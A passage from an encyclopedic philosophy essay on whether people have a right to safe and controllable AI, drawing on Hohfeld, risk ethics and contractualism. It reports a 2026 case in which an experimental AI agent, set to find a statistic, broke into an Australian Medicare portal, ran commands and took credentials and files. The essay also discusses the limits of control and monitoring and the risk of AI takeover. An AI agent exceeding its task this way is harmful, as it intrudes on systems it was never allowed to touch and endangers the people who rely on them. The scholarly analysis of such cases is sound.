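# Whether there is a right to safe and controllable AI, and whether it requires anyone to provide oversight

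## What a right to safe and controllable AI would be

The proposed right to safe and controllable AI would entitle every person not to be endangered by artificial intelligence systems, or to have human beings keep the power to direct, correct and stop them. Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners think people already have this right, morally or under human rights law. Others think legislators would have to create it, or doubt that it would add anything to existing rights. Its supporters disagree about whether it would only forbid companies and states to endanger people, or also oblige somebody to test AI systems, watch them and step in when they go wrong.

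Suppose a woman in Australia has never used an AI system and has her health insurance through Medicare, the country's universal public programme. In June 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using a browser and other software) got into a website of Medicare statistics without permission. The American company OpenAI was training and evaluating the agent internally, and had set it to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was experimental, that OpenAI never intended to release it, and that it ran without the full safeguards of the public products. Once inside the website, the agent ran commands, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

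*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the defence minister's assurance that the portal held no medical histories, individual claims or bank details, so the woman's own records were not exposed. Nothing happened to her, and the risk to her may have been small. But nobody at OpenAI had chosen the portal as a harmless target. OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend, and an agent that searched for an answer in one government system could have searched in another.

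She also had no way of finding out. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the message the next afternoon. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that credentials were accessed, which its later statement contradicts.

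Three parties might owe this woman something. OpenAI trained the agent. Her own government ran the portal, failed to notice the intrusion, and had no law requiring OpenAI to report it. The United States, where OpenAI is based, allowed it to train such models.

### Claims and duties

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) sorted rights by their logical form, and philosophers still widely accept his scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains. The kind that matters most here is the claim. Person A has a claim that B do something exactly when B owes A a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her, and a child has a claim against abuse because everyone has a duty not to abuse her. Anyone who asserts a claim-right to safe AI therefore has to be able to say who owes the matching duty and what they owe, and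 "everyone deserves safe AI" leaves both unspecified.

Hohfeld's other three elements describe the rest of the Australian case well. A privilege is the absence of a duty. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notifying the government was at their discretion. In Hohfeld's terms, they had a legal privilege to keep quiet, which means Australians had no legal claim to disclosure. A power is the ability to change such positions, as parliament can by passing a law that turns the privilege into a duty. An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. If the woman had an immunity attached to her claim to safety, her government could not cancel the claim by licensing a company.

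The words "owes A" in the definition carry a lot of weight. Rich people may have a duty to give to charity without owing the money to any particular person, and someone who fails in that duty does wrong but wrongs nobody. When the duty runs to someone, a breach wrongs her, and she can normally expect an apology and compensation. Benefiting from a duty is not enough to make it run to you. A wife has a strong interest in the lottery paying out on her husband's winning ticket, and still has no right that it do so. The same could be true of AI safety. Australia already has laws against breaking into computers, and the woman is better off for them, but it does not follow that a company that breaks one has wronged *her*. (OpenAI did apologise. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) the company wrote "We are sorry" and promised to rebuild trust with Australians. Companies apologise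 for many reasons, though, so this is poor evidence about what they owe.)

A government can have a good reason for a policy without owing that policy to anyone. It might pay for safety testing because it expects breaches to cost more than tests, and stop paying when it no longer expects this. No particular person would then have a complaint. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game because they override ordinary social aims, such as making a country richer, even when violating the right would serve the aim better. That is why campaigners want a right and not just a policy. But as the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan has pointed out, a Hohfeldian claim establishes who owes a duty to whom and leaves open how weighty the duty is. Anyone who thinks the right should block a lucrative but risky training run therefore has to argue separately for its weight.

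Philosophers have also long disagreed about what claims are for. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, so that she can waive it. Interest theorists hold that a right serves its holder's interests. In the best-known version, by Joseph Raz, someone has a right when some aspect of her well-being is reason enough to put others under a duty. Under will theory, infants could not have a right to safe AI, because they cannot waive anything. Interest theory allows infants to have the right, but its defenders face a harder problem. They have to show that one person's interest in avoiding a very small risk is enough, taken alone, to put a company on the other side of the world under a duty.

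### Moral, human and legal rights

A moral right rests on moral reasons and holds whether or not it is in any statute, while a legal right comes from the law of some society. For example, in the Australian case, a person can think that OpenAI wronged Australians by staying silent for a month and still accept that it broke no reporting law.

Human rights are hard to classify as either moral or legal. Philosophers argue over whether they are moral rights that people have simply because they are human, while lawyers can point to treaties that states have signed. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) rely on legal documents. They cite the rights to life and to security of person in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not bind states, and in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which does. From these they conclude that people have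 a right to be protected by their governments from catastrophic harm by AI. The articles they cite are general, so the right to protection from AI is their inference, and a reader could accept the right to life and still dispute how far it extends.

On this legal reading, the woman's claim is mainly against a government. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual position, in which states bear most of the formal obligations, including a duty to make sure that private actors within their control or influence respect human rights, while the guidelines for businesses are non-binding "soft law". But if she has a moral claim, OpenAI can owe her the duty directly.

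### Duties to refrain and duties to provide

A negative duty is a duty not to do something to the right-holder. If OpenAI owed the woman a duty not to run an agent that breaks into her hospital's computers, that duty would be negative. A positive duty is a duty to do or provide something for the right-holder. If her government owed her an independent test of such agents before anyone connects them to the internet, that duty would be positive.

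The same right can impose both a duty to provide something and a duty not to interfere with it. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) uses the example of health care. A right to health care mainly obliges the state to provide it, but also forbids anyone to interfere with a person's access to it. The paper bases its proposal on the duty not to interfere, on the ground that there is no reason to make every AI system provide health care but good reason to forbid all of them to obstruct access to it.

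Everybody can honour negative duties at once by leaving other people alone, whereas positive duties can require more money than is available. Enforcement narrows this difference in cost, because a police force and courts that stop assaults may cost more than a welfare system. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein concluded that all rights are positive when it comes to state enforcement.

AI also blurs the line between positive and negative duties in another way. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a "failure to prevent" offence proposed by a review for the Australian government. A company would commit the offence by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The duty is positive because the company has to take those steps. But the company commits no offence unless its model behaves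 harmfully, which looks like the negative duty not to hurt people. A person can avoid burgling her neighbour by staying at home, but a company with an agent on the open internet may have to test and watch the agent to avoid doing similar harm.

### Safe, controllable, or both

Campaigners usually pair "safe" with "controllable", but a system can have either property without the other. Developers who publish a chatbot's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on) have no oversight of it once other people deploy it, and those people can remove its restrictions by further training. If such a chatbot is weak and people use it for text adventures, it is harmless even though its developers can't correct it. Conversely, a system that a company can switch off at any time may still do damage before anyone thinks to switch it off. An operator can also stop a system without destroying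 it. Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and state, from a kill-switch, which deletes it permanently.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that people use interchangeably. Control works before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Examples include a sandbox that an agent cannot leave and a person who can shut the agent down in time. Oversight is part of governance, happens after the event, or both. It detects failures, remedies them, or gives people an incentive to avoid future ones. Accident reports, appeals and liability are examples. Both control and oversight depend on monitoring, which means observing and recording what a system does.

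In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a kind of oversight, but control failed in June. Its retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" found the breach almost two months late. This matters for the content of a right because a good investigation afterwards can satisfy a claim to an explanation or a remedy, but not a claim that an agent not break into a system. Oversight also cannot prevent harm by itself. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its faults, protects nobody until someone fixes the faults or keeps the system off the market. Manheim and Homewood make the general point that all preventive oversight needs control.

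They also argue that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible. Some systems act faster than a person can react, and others make changes, for instance to complex software, that even its developers often do not understand. This is a problem for a right to controllable AI, because if nobody knows how to control a system, nobody can owe the woman control of that system. The only duty left that would satisfy her claim is a duty not to build it or not to run it, which would cost a company much more than hiring inspectors.

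### Who would hold the right

These debates involve four kinds of right-holder, whose positions differ. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of three. The first is the user, such as the driver of a partly automated car, who has chosen the machine but must stay alert and take over when prompted. The second is the person a system decides about, such as a job candidate. An AI agent scores her recorded interview using her facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, and she never sees the score or learns how the system arrived at it. The third is the bystander, such as a pedestrian on the pavement, who did not choose to be involved.

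A user can often decline the product or sue the seller under a contract, and the candidate can at least ask for a human to look again. The pedestrian can do none of these things. The woman in Australia is in the same position with respect to OpenAI's agent, so her case is a better test of whether people have a right to safe AI simply because they are people.

The public as a whole is the fourth candidate. Alexander and Simon hold that states must protect people from AI as individuals, as members of communities and as a species. Some harms seem to require a collective right-holder, above all human extinction, because extinction is a greater loss than the sum of individual deaths. The difficulty with a collective right is that someone must be entitled to complain on the public's behalf, and to waive the claim if anyone can.

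What "controllable" means also depends on who holds the right. A car that obeys its driver perfectly is controllable for the driver but may still terrify a pedestrian. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require a system under meaningful human control to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and they acknowledge that it is hard to settle who those people are. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) includes a user's right to help from a human being, particularly in public services, but it lists human oversight among the things that states should require of developers and deployers. That leaves open whether any individual has a claim to the oversight itself.

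### The question in late 2026

Governments have begun to write some of these duties into law, although philosophers have not agreed on who is owed them. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their own agents got into outside systems. On the day Australia announced the Medicare breach, leading AI companies warned the United Nations Security Council about the risks of AI to humanity. OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" in its September statement. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans a regulator that can penalise companies, compulsory incident reporting and independent evaluation of models, and CNA reports that the bill will go to parliament in 2027. Mayger (2026) notes in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the information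 in the Medicare case was not sensitive personal data, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor. Because the government is legislating about what such agents might do in future, the law will rest far more on exposure to risk than on harm already done.

### Four views

On the negative view, people have only a claim not to be endangered by companies, states and their AI systems. On the positive view, they also have a claim to protection, so somebody owes them testing, monitoring and oversight. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have such an obligation whether public or private enterprises control the AI. On the freedom view, people have a claim against living under the unchecked power of a company or machine, even if it never uses that power against them. On the sceptical view, there is no distinct right to safe and controllable AI, either because older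 rights and ordinary regulation already cover whatever is sound in the idea or because nobody can specify who would owe what to whom.

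## The negative view: a right not to be endangered

Nearly everyone accepts that each person has a claim that others not kill or injure her. Defenders of the negative view try to derive as much as they can from that claim alone. On their view, a company with a dangerous AI system has roughly the same duty as a gun owner. It must keep the danger away from other people, but it does not have to improve their lives.

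This modesty is the main argument for the view. A company in San Francisco can owe such a duty to everyone on Earth, because it can fulfil the duty to all of them by not running the system. It is also clear that whoever creates the danger owes the duty, whereas a claim to testing or monitoring leaves open which company or government has to provide it. And a state can enforce the duty even if its citizens agree about little else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the American libertarian philosopher thought that a set of negative rights was the only part of ethics any society should coercively demand.

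Someone can be endangered without being harmed. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare statistics portal, but the Australian woman came to no harm. If her right is only a right against harm, OpenAI respected it. Defenders of the negative view can say that the company wronged her only if her right also covers a risk of harm.

### From harm to the chance of harm

They could refuse to extend the right and judge actions only by their outcomes. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows the problem with this in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He imagines an engineer who does not bother to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy transport crosses it, although the bridge has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds. If only outcomes count, she did the right thing, but nobody could have known that when she made her decision. A right that works like this gives an AI company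 no guidance before it runs a system. It is even less useful against human extinction, because people would have grounds for complaint only once nobody was left to complain.

The usual argument for extending the right uses a game of Russian roulette. In the version in Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire and B never finds out. Philosophers call this a "pure" risk, because it produces neither injury nor fear. Yet A has plainly done something to B. No amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish A for it. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, and it cannot be B's right not to be harmed, since A did not harm him.

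In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) concludes that we have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, a claim he calls the Risk Thesis. He supports it by pointing to what it explains. Researchers may expose a volunteer to radiation only if she consents, which makes sense if she has a right that her consent can waive. The same right explains why people may sometimes use force against someone who endangers them, and why someone whose risky act injures another usually has to pay. McCarthy also argues that this right can replace the right not to be harmed. He says that knowingly harming someone is imposing a risk of harm on her with a probability of one, and that if people had both rights, an injurer would owe compensation twice, which he considers absurd.

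McCarthy takes much of his framework from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, including her views that people may sometimes permissibly infringe a right and that they then owe compensation. But Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, rejected the Risk Thesis. By McCarthy's account, she did so partly because it would count trivial acts as infringements. Driving past a stranger might give that person a one in ten million chance of death, and it seems odd to say that every passing driver infringes the stranger's rights.

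The legal philosopher John Oberdiek takes a third position, that imposing a risk on someone diminishes her autonomy even if the risk causes no harm. If somebody buries a mine in the field you cross on your way to work, you lack the safe route you think you have, even if you never step on the mine. A review of Oberdiek's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains why he needs such an argument. If imposing a risk is wrong in itself, its wrongness can't depend on the injury, which may never happen, or on the victim's distress, since she may never know about the risk.

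Oberdiek and others go further and call the risk itself a harm. Rowe disputes this in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* The objection is plausible, because B's life goes exactly as it would have gone if A had stayed at home. But the negative view can hold even if risk is not a harm, because people can wrong each other without doing harm. Someone who lets himself into your house while you are away, naps on the sofa and leaves no trace has infringed your rights. McCarthy needs only the weaker claim that a risk leaves its bearer *prospectively* worse off. However, a defender who agrees with Joseph Raz that rights rest on some aspect of the holder's well-being must say which aspect a pure risk affects. The loss of safe options is a better answer than most.

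### The problem of paralysis

If every risk infringes a right, then many ordinary activities do too. Using a toaster carries a chance, which may be one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving, heating a house and lighting a stove also endanger people. Hansson remarks that a strict right of this kind "would make human society impossible". It would also make software impossible, because a company that releases a spelling checker cannot rule out that a wrong correction will lead to a wrongly filled prescription. Since such a right forbids spelling checkers as well as dangerous AI agents, it gives no reason to worry about the agents in particular.

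The obvious fix is a threshold, so that people have a right only against *high* risks. Regulators already think in terms of thresholds. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pointed out that a believer in rights has trouble justifying any such number, since the natural rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation. A tradition that sets no minimum size for harms has no clear basis for setting a minimum probability.

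Thresholds also lead to strange conclusions. Suppose someone loads one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, aims it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger once. The man's chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below a threshold of 1 in 500,000. It still seems permissible for a bystander to knock the gun away.

Another of McCarthy's cases matters more for AI. A character called Smith wants to dispose of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. If he dumps it in the river, a million people each face a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between these figures, using the pond infringes a right but using the river does not. Yet using the river kills one person on average, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that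 it kills at least one. Under a threshold, then, a polluter can avoid infringing rights by spreading the risk thinly over many people. Companies that release a model worldwide always spread its risks over many people, as Smith does when he uses the river.

Someone would also have to measure the risk. Hansson notes that even for common diseases, good epidemiological studies can miss an added lifetime risk of death of 1 in 100, which is a thousand times a limit of 1 in 100,000. For an AI catastrophe, there is no series of past cases to study. Hansson also observes that experts make mistakes, and that for everyone else the chance that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger. If a company announces that its new model has a one in a million chance of causing disaster, the chance that the calculation contains an error is surely much higher than one in a million.

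The philosopher Smith keeps the threshold but changes what it measures. On his "normic" account, a risk is high when the harm would need no special explanation if it occurred. The sleeping man's death would need none, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If toast killed the neighbour, there would have to be an explanation, such as bad wiring, a gas leak or a cook who fell asleep. Spreading a normic risk over a crowd does not eliminate it. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die, then it would be normal for some particular person downstream to die, and that person has a complaint.

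Smith's account suits AI agents rather well. A few years ago, if an agent had broken into a government website while looking up a statistic, that would have needed a lot of explanation. It needs much less now that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed incidents of this kind, so running such an agent without full safeguards looks more like playing roulette than making toast. The account helps less with extinction. Some researchers would see a takeover by a very capable AI system as the natural result of building one, while others would think it needed a long explanation. They already disagree about this, and a theory of rights won't settle it.

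### Paying for risks, or sharing them

McCarthy avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. If I suddenly need a little of your drug to save my life while you are away on holiday, I may take it, although I infringe your right and owe you compensation. The more an infringement burdens you, the more good it must do to be justified. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 10 chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a 1 in 100 chance of a hundred-unit harm. On this scale, a car journey needs very little justification, speeding needs a reason such as a critically injured passenger, and exposing a person to high levels of radiation normally cannot be justified.

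Smith objects that this makes rights too weak, since a wish for toast could outweigh your neighbour's right. McCarthy's sliding scale also has trouble distinguishing making toast from playing roulette on a neighbour at very long odds, when the risk and the pleasure may be equal. McCarthy suggests that they differ because the roulette player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour in exchange for a slice of toast from a third party. Although this man wants only the toast, his conduct is hardly any better than that of someone who plays for pleasure.

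AI raises a further worry about whose good counts. Developers say that their systems will cure diseases, and if a large enough benefit to patients could outweigh a small risk to everybody, the right against risk might permit most of what the companies want to do. McCarthy allows for two possible limits but doesn't commit to either. Some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to justify, and perhaps at least one person has to gain more than the right-holder loses.

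Could people simply consent to the risks? If everybody's actual consent is necessary, Hansson answers, everybody has a veto over everybody else's car and coal stove, and the result is "a society of stalemates". Hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions, fares no better with him, because reasonable people follow different rules when they decide under uncertainty. (Whether a public could consent collectively, by voting, is a question for the freedom view.)

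Compensation looks more promising, and Nozick made it central to his theory. He was thinking about people who live alongside a dominant protection agency, a kind of private police force, and insist on enforcing their own rights. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) summarises his argument that such people impose enormous risks on their neighbours, through open conflict or the fear of it. The agency may therefore prohibit what they do, but it must compensate the people it stops. Applied to AI, this would mean that a public that shut down a laboratory might owe the laboratory compensation. Nozick did treat Russian roulette differently from mining, trains and driving, because he thought it had no value for society and was not a normal or important part of people's lives. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is not a normal part of anyone's life,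 but its developers would certainly say that it is valuable.

McCarthy considers two rules for how those who impose risks should compensate those who bear them. Under the first, the risk-imposer pays at once. If you face a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 and you value money in the ordinary way, $10 compensates you. Under the second, which he calls the Natural Lottery Rule, the risk-imposer pays you the full $100 if you suffer the loss and nothing if you don't. Under either rule, the risk leaves you no worse off in expectation. McCarthy prefers the lottery rule for most risks because it requires far fewer payments and nobody has to work out the probability of harm. Not needing the probability would be a great advantage with AI, where nobody can work it out. The rule also explains why most people who make toast owe their neighbours nothing for the risk of fire, since they never start one.

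But the lottery compensates people only if somebody is certain to pay. A company that causes a very large disaster will go bankrupt before it has compensated everyone, and it can't compensate the people who died. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* concludes from this that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair, even if the harm is of a kind that can be repaired. An AI company might satisfy this principle by insuring against a leak of ordinary customer records, but no insurance would be enough to let it risk a catastrophe.

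Hansson instead starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and allows an exception when the risk belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He argues that it isn't enough for total benefits to exceed total risks, because that would let a factory poison its neighbours for the good of distant customers. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, because a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit you. But you and the stranger both gain from an arrangement that lets everyone drive. People also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives beside the factory that makes a product you do use. Hansson requires the system to be equitable because otherwise a class of workers in dangerous jobs would have no complaint so long as they were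 slightly better off than they would be outside society altogether.

This reply fits AI better than the others do, and the industry as it stands would have difficulty satisfying it. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to drive. By contrast, only a handful of companies can train frontier models, while everyone on earth bears whatever risk comes with it, including people who will never use one. To satisfy Hansson, a developer would have to show the woman in Australia that the arrangement gives *her* a fair share of the advantages, and a forecast of economic growth would not be enough. The developer would also have to justify exposing her to the risk, whereas ordinary risk-benefit analysis requires it to justify only the risk itself.

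### Eight billion people and one chance in a thousand

All of these replies deal with people one at a time. To see where that leads, suppose a new AI system would give each of 8 billion people a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The risks could be independent, as they would be if the system occasionally gave fatal medical advice (the *scattered* case), or there could be a single 1 in 1,000 chance that the system kills everybody (the *all-or-nothing* case).

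| | Scattered | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 999 in 1,000 |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

In the scattered case, the number of deaths will almost certainly fall within ten thousand of 8 million, while in the all-or-nothing case it will be either zero or 8 billion. Each person faces the same 1/1,000 chance of death in both cases. If death counts as a harm of 100 units, each person bears a burden of 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 units on McCarthy's measure, and so has the same complaint in both. Most people nevertheless think that the chance of extinction is much worse.

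Contractualists have thought hardest about complaints of this sort. Contractualism, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, is the view that an act is right if one can justify it to each person affected individually. On this view, many people's small complaints do not add up to outweigh one person's large complaint. Contractualists would therefore save Ann's life rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

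Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, extended the theory to cases where nobody knows who will lose. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of no protection, so about a thousand will die. Frick asks what would be best for a single child. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to her and the safe one 8. The same is true of every child, so the risky vaccine is justifiable to each of them. This is "ex ante" contractualism, which discounts each person's complaint by the probability, before anyone knows the outcome, that they will suffer the harm.

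In the AI example, Frick's method rates both forms of the danger equally, because the strongest complaint is the same. "Ex post" contractualists look instead at the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. They reject the risky vaccine, since it is statistically certain that some child will die and that her complaint will be greater than anyone's complaint about a leg. It is less clear what they should say about AI. In the scattered case someone is sure to have a complaint about dying, whereas in the all-or-nothing case there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody will. An ex post contractualist who takes account of this difference may have to conclude that gambling with extinction is easier to justify than scattered deaths, the reverse of what most people believe.

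Rüger objects that Frick's method, ex ante contractualism, gives too much weight to ignorance. In one case, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and twenty-five of very thick glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which kills the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, which leaves those hostages disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would spare Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so her prospects come to about 9.6 if he shoots that box and about 9.5 if he shoots the others. Under ex ante contractualism, you should then have the person in the ordinary box killed. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should matter, and he thinks that Frick has indirectly allowed small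 complaints to be added together.

Much AI risk is probably a matter of ignorance too. When a developer decides whether to run a finished model, the model's parameters may already determine whether it would turn on people. The 1 in 1,000 then reflects the developer's ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third option, on which complaints depend on objective risk and not on what anybody knows. Under that rule, people's complaint against running a model that would in fact kill them is close to the full complaint against death. The developer can't tell whether it has such a model, so it can't use the rule to decide what to do today, but the rule makes testing look much more urgent than the figure of 0.1 units suggests.

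This is only a small problem for the negative view in the example as given. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death is ten times the highest limit that Hansson could easily find anyone proposing, so each person's own claim is enough to rule out the system in either form, and nobody needs to show that extinction is worse. But the result depends on the numbers. If the all-or-nothing chance were 1 in 10 million, each person's risk would be below every limit on Hansson's list, yet the average number of deaths would still be 800, and they would come about through extinction. If the chance stayed at 1 in 1,000 but the same system would cure diseases that would otherwise kill 2 in every 1,000 people, everyone's prospects would improve, and Frick's argument about the single child would support running it despite the extinction risk.

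Some critics doubt that contractualists can avoid this problem. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of their principles amount to adding up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante version also can't explain why the eventual victims of a permissible practice should be compensated. That matters here because compensation is one of the few things that separate the two forms of the danger. After 8 million scattered deaths, there would still be people to pay compensation and bereaved families to receive it.

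Someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 million deaths must therefore base that judgement on something other than individual complaints, such as the value of future generations or a right that humanity holds as a group. The negative view is compatible with both, but doesn't include them.

### Building the right into the machine

The duty described so far falls on the people who build and run AI systems. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, by the engineer Ondrej Bajgar and the legal scholar Jan Horenovsky, proposes also building the prohibitions into the systems themselves. An AI system would pursue whatever goal its owner gave it, as long as it respected a list of negative human rights, such as the rights to life, security of the person and property. An international convention would set the list, and a court or similar body would make the final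 decision on what counts as a violation. The system would learn to predict the court's rulings, much as a company's lawyers do, and would reject any plan that the court would probably find in violation.

Bajgar and Horenovsky leave positive rights to the state because they think it is the natural party to owe them. They also expect states to agree more readily on a short list of prohibitions. "No one wants dangerous AI autonomously violating human rights in their streets," they write, and they include authoritarian governments in this. (They set military and security uses aside, which is where one would expect the disagreement.)

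They also have an answer to paralysis. They point out that even an absolute legal right doesn't forbid every act with some tiny chance of violating it. Every violation brings a penalty, but the penalty is finite, so a system can include it in its planning. This does allow ordinary devices such as a toaster to operate, but it is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that a system should never violate human rights in pursuit of its goals. A large enough gain can outweigh a finite penalty, and a penalty deters nothing if no court survives to impose it. For the gravest risks, their proposal needs a real prohibition with a threshold, which brings back every difficulty about thresholds.

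The proposal also needs someone to negotiate the convention, run the court and check that the systems predict its rulings correctly. Making a machine comply with a negative right requires these institutions, though it doesn't follow that each person has a claim to them.

### Oversight as a condition of going ahead

On the negative view, an AI company that runs no dangerous system has no duty to test, monitor or supervise anything. But under each of Hansson's rules, nobody should be exposed to a risk unless some condition is met, and oversight can be such a condition. In the same way, people owe it to others to have working brakes only if they drive.

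A positive duty would require a company to oversee its system well enough to make the remaining risk permissible. The conditional duty forbids only running the system without such oversight, so the company can satisfy it either by overseeing the system or by leaving it switched off. Whether oversight is good enough has to be judged by its results. If a team of reviewers cuts each person's chance of being killed from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the remaining risk is still too high, and the company is still not permitted to run the system. Accident reports and appeals can help with compensation and with the next system, but only control, in Manheim and Homewood's sense, can make the present one safe to run.

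If the company has to justify exposing the woman to a risk, that is another reason to test, because it has to know roughly what the risk is, and with a new model it can't know without testing. An untested system may be harmless, but its developer doesn't know enough to tell her so. This resembles the precautionary principle in law, except that the demand for testing comes from a person's claim rather than from a policy about uncertainty.

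Before a system runs, the conditional duty is negative in the sense that matters, because a company can meet it by not running the system. A company that does want to run its system will have to hire testers, keep logs and have people on call at night, as it would under a positive duty. But if it closes down tomorrow and dismisses all its testers, the woman has no complaint, whereas someone with a right to be protected might have one.

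This is harder to maintain after a system has been released. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it can no longer prevent the model from being run. A hospital may have come to depend on a system so heavily that shutting it down suddenly would kill patients. When the company can no longer do R, only O is left of its duty, and O is something it has to provide. The best reply is that the company created this situation. Someone who digs a pit beside a footpath has to fence it. Putting up the fence is a positive act, but he owes it because he dug the pit, and a passer-by who merely notices the pit doesn't owe one. This reply keeps the view consistent. It also makes publication a very serious step, since the company may be taking on a duty of supervision that it can't carry out, in which case it should not publish.

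The negative view is limited because it binds only those who create the danger. McCarthy's theory permits others to step in. Just as a bystander may knock the revolver out of A's hand, a government may stop or punish a company that wrongly endangers people, so long as its response is proportionate. The negative view therefore allows inspectors and licences, but it does not require anyone to protect people from dangers that others create. Duties to protect belong to the positive view, and the American philosopher Henry Shue counted them among the three kinds of duty that every basic right involves. If the United States lets a company run an unsafe agent and Australia never checks its own portal for intruders, then on the negative view only the company has wronged the woman.

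## The positive view: a right to be protected

Defenders of the positive view think the Australian woman may have a complaint against her own government and the American one, as well as against OpenAI. Neither government started the agent, but on this view people can wrong her by failing to protect her as well as by endangering her. Meeting this claim costs more than meeting the negative one, because somebody who has done nothing dangerous has to pay for inspectors. Its defenders therefore need to show that somebody owes her the protection, not merely that she would benefit from it.

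Most defenses of the positive view start from Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about hunger and American foreign policy. To show that a right to food is no odder than a right not to be assaulted, Shue examined what it takes for someone to be secure from assault.

### From a right to a guarantee

On Shue's definition, a person with a moral right can justifiably demand that others guarantee her actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. Phillips (2020), in *The Structure of Human Rights*, explains each phrase. "Enjoyment" refers to the thing itself. A woman in hospital after a mugging still has her right to physical security, but she wanted the security itself. "Guarantee" means that other people have made arrangements so that a person's safety doesn't depend on luck. If your neighbour could beat you up whenever he liked but hasn't because he is in a good mood this year, you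 are unhurt, but nobody has guaranteed your safety. (This neighbour matters far more on the freedom view.) "Standard threats" are threats that are real, foreseeable, avoidable and remediable, so nobody owes you a guarantee against everything.

The argument about physical security then goes like this:

1. People have a right to physical security, so they can demand that others guarantee it against standard threats.
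2. Other people are a standard threat. They lose their tempers, get desperate and ignore their obligations.
3. A duty not to attack anyone does nothing about the people who ignore it. If there were no other duty, your safety would depend on everybody's good behaviour.
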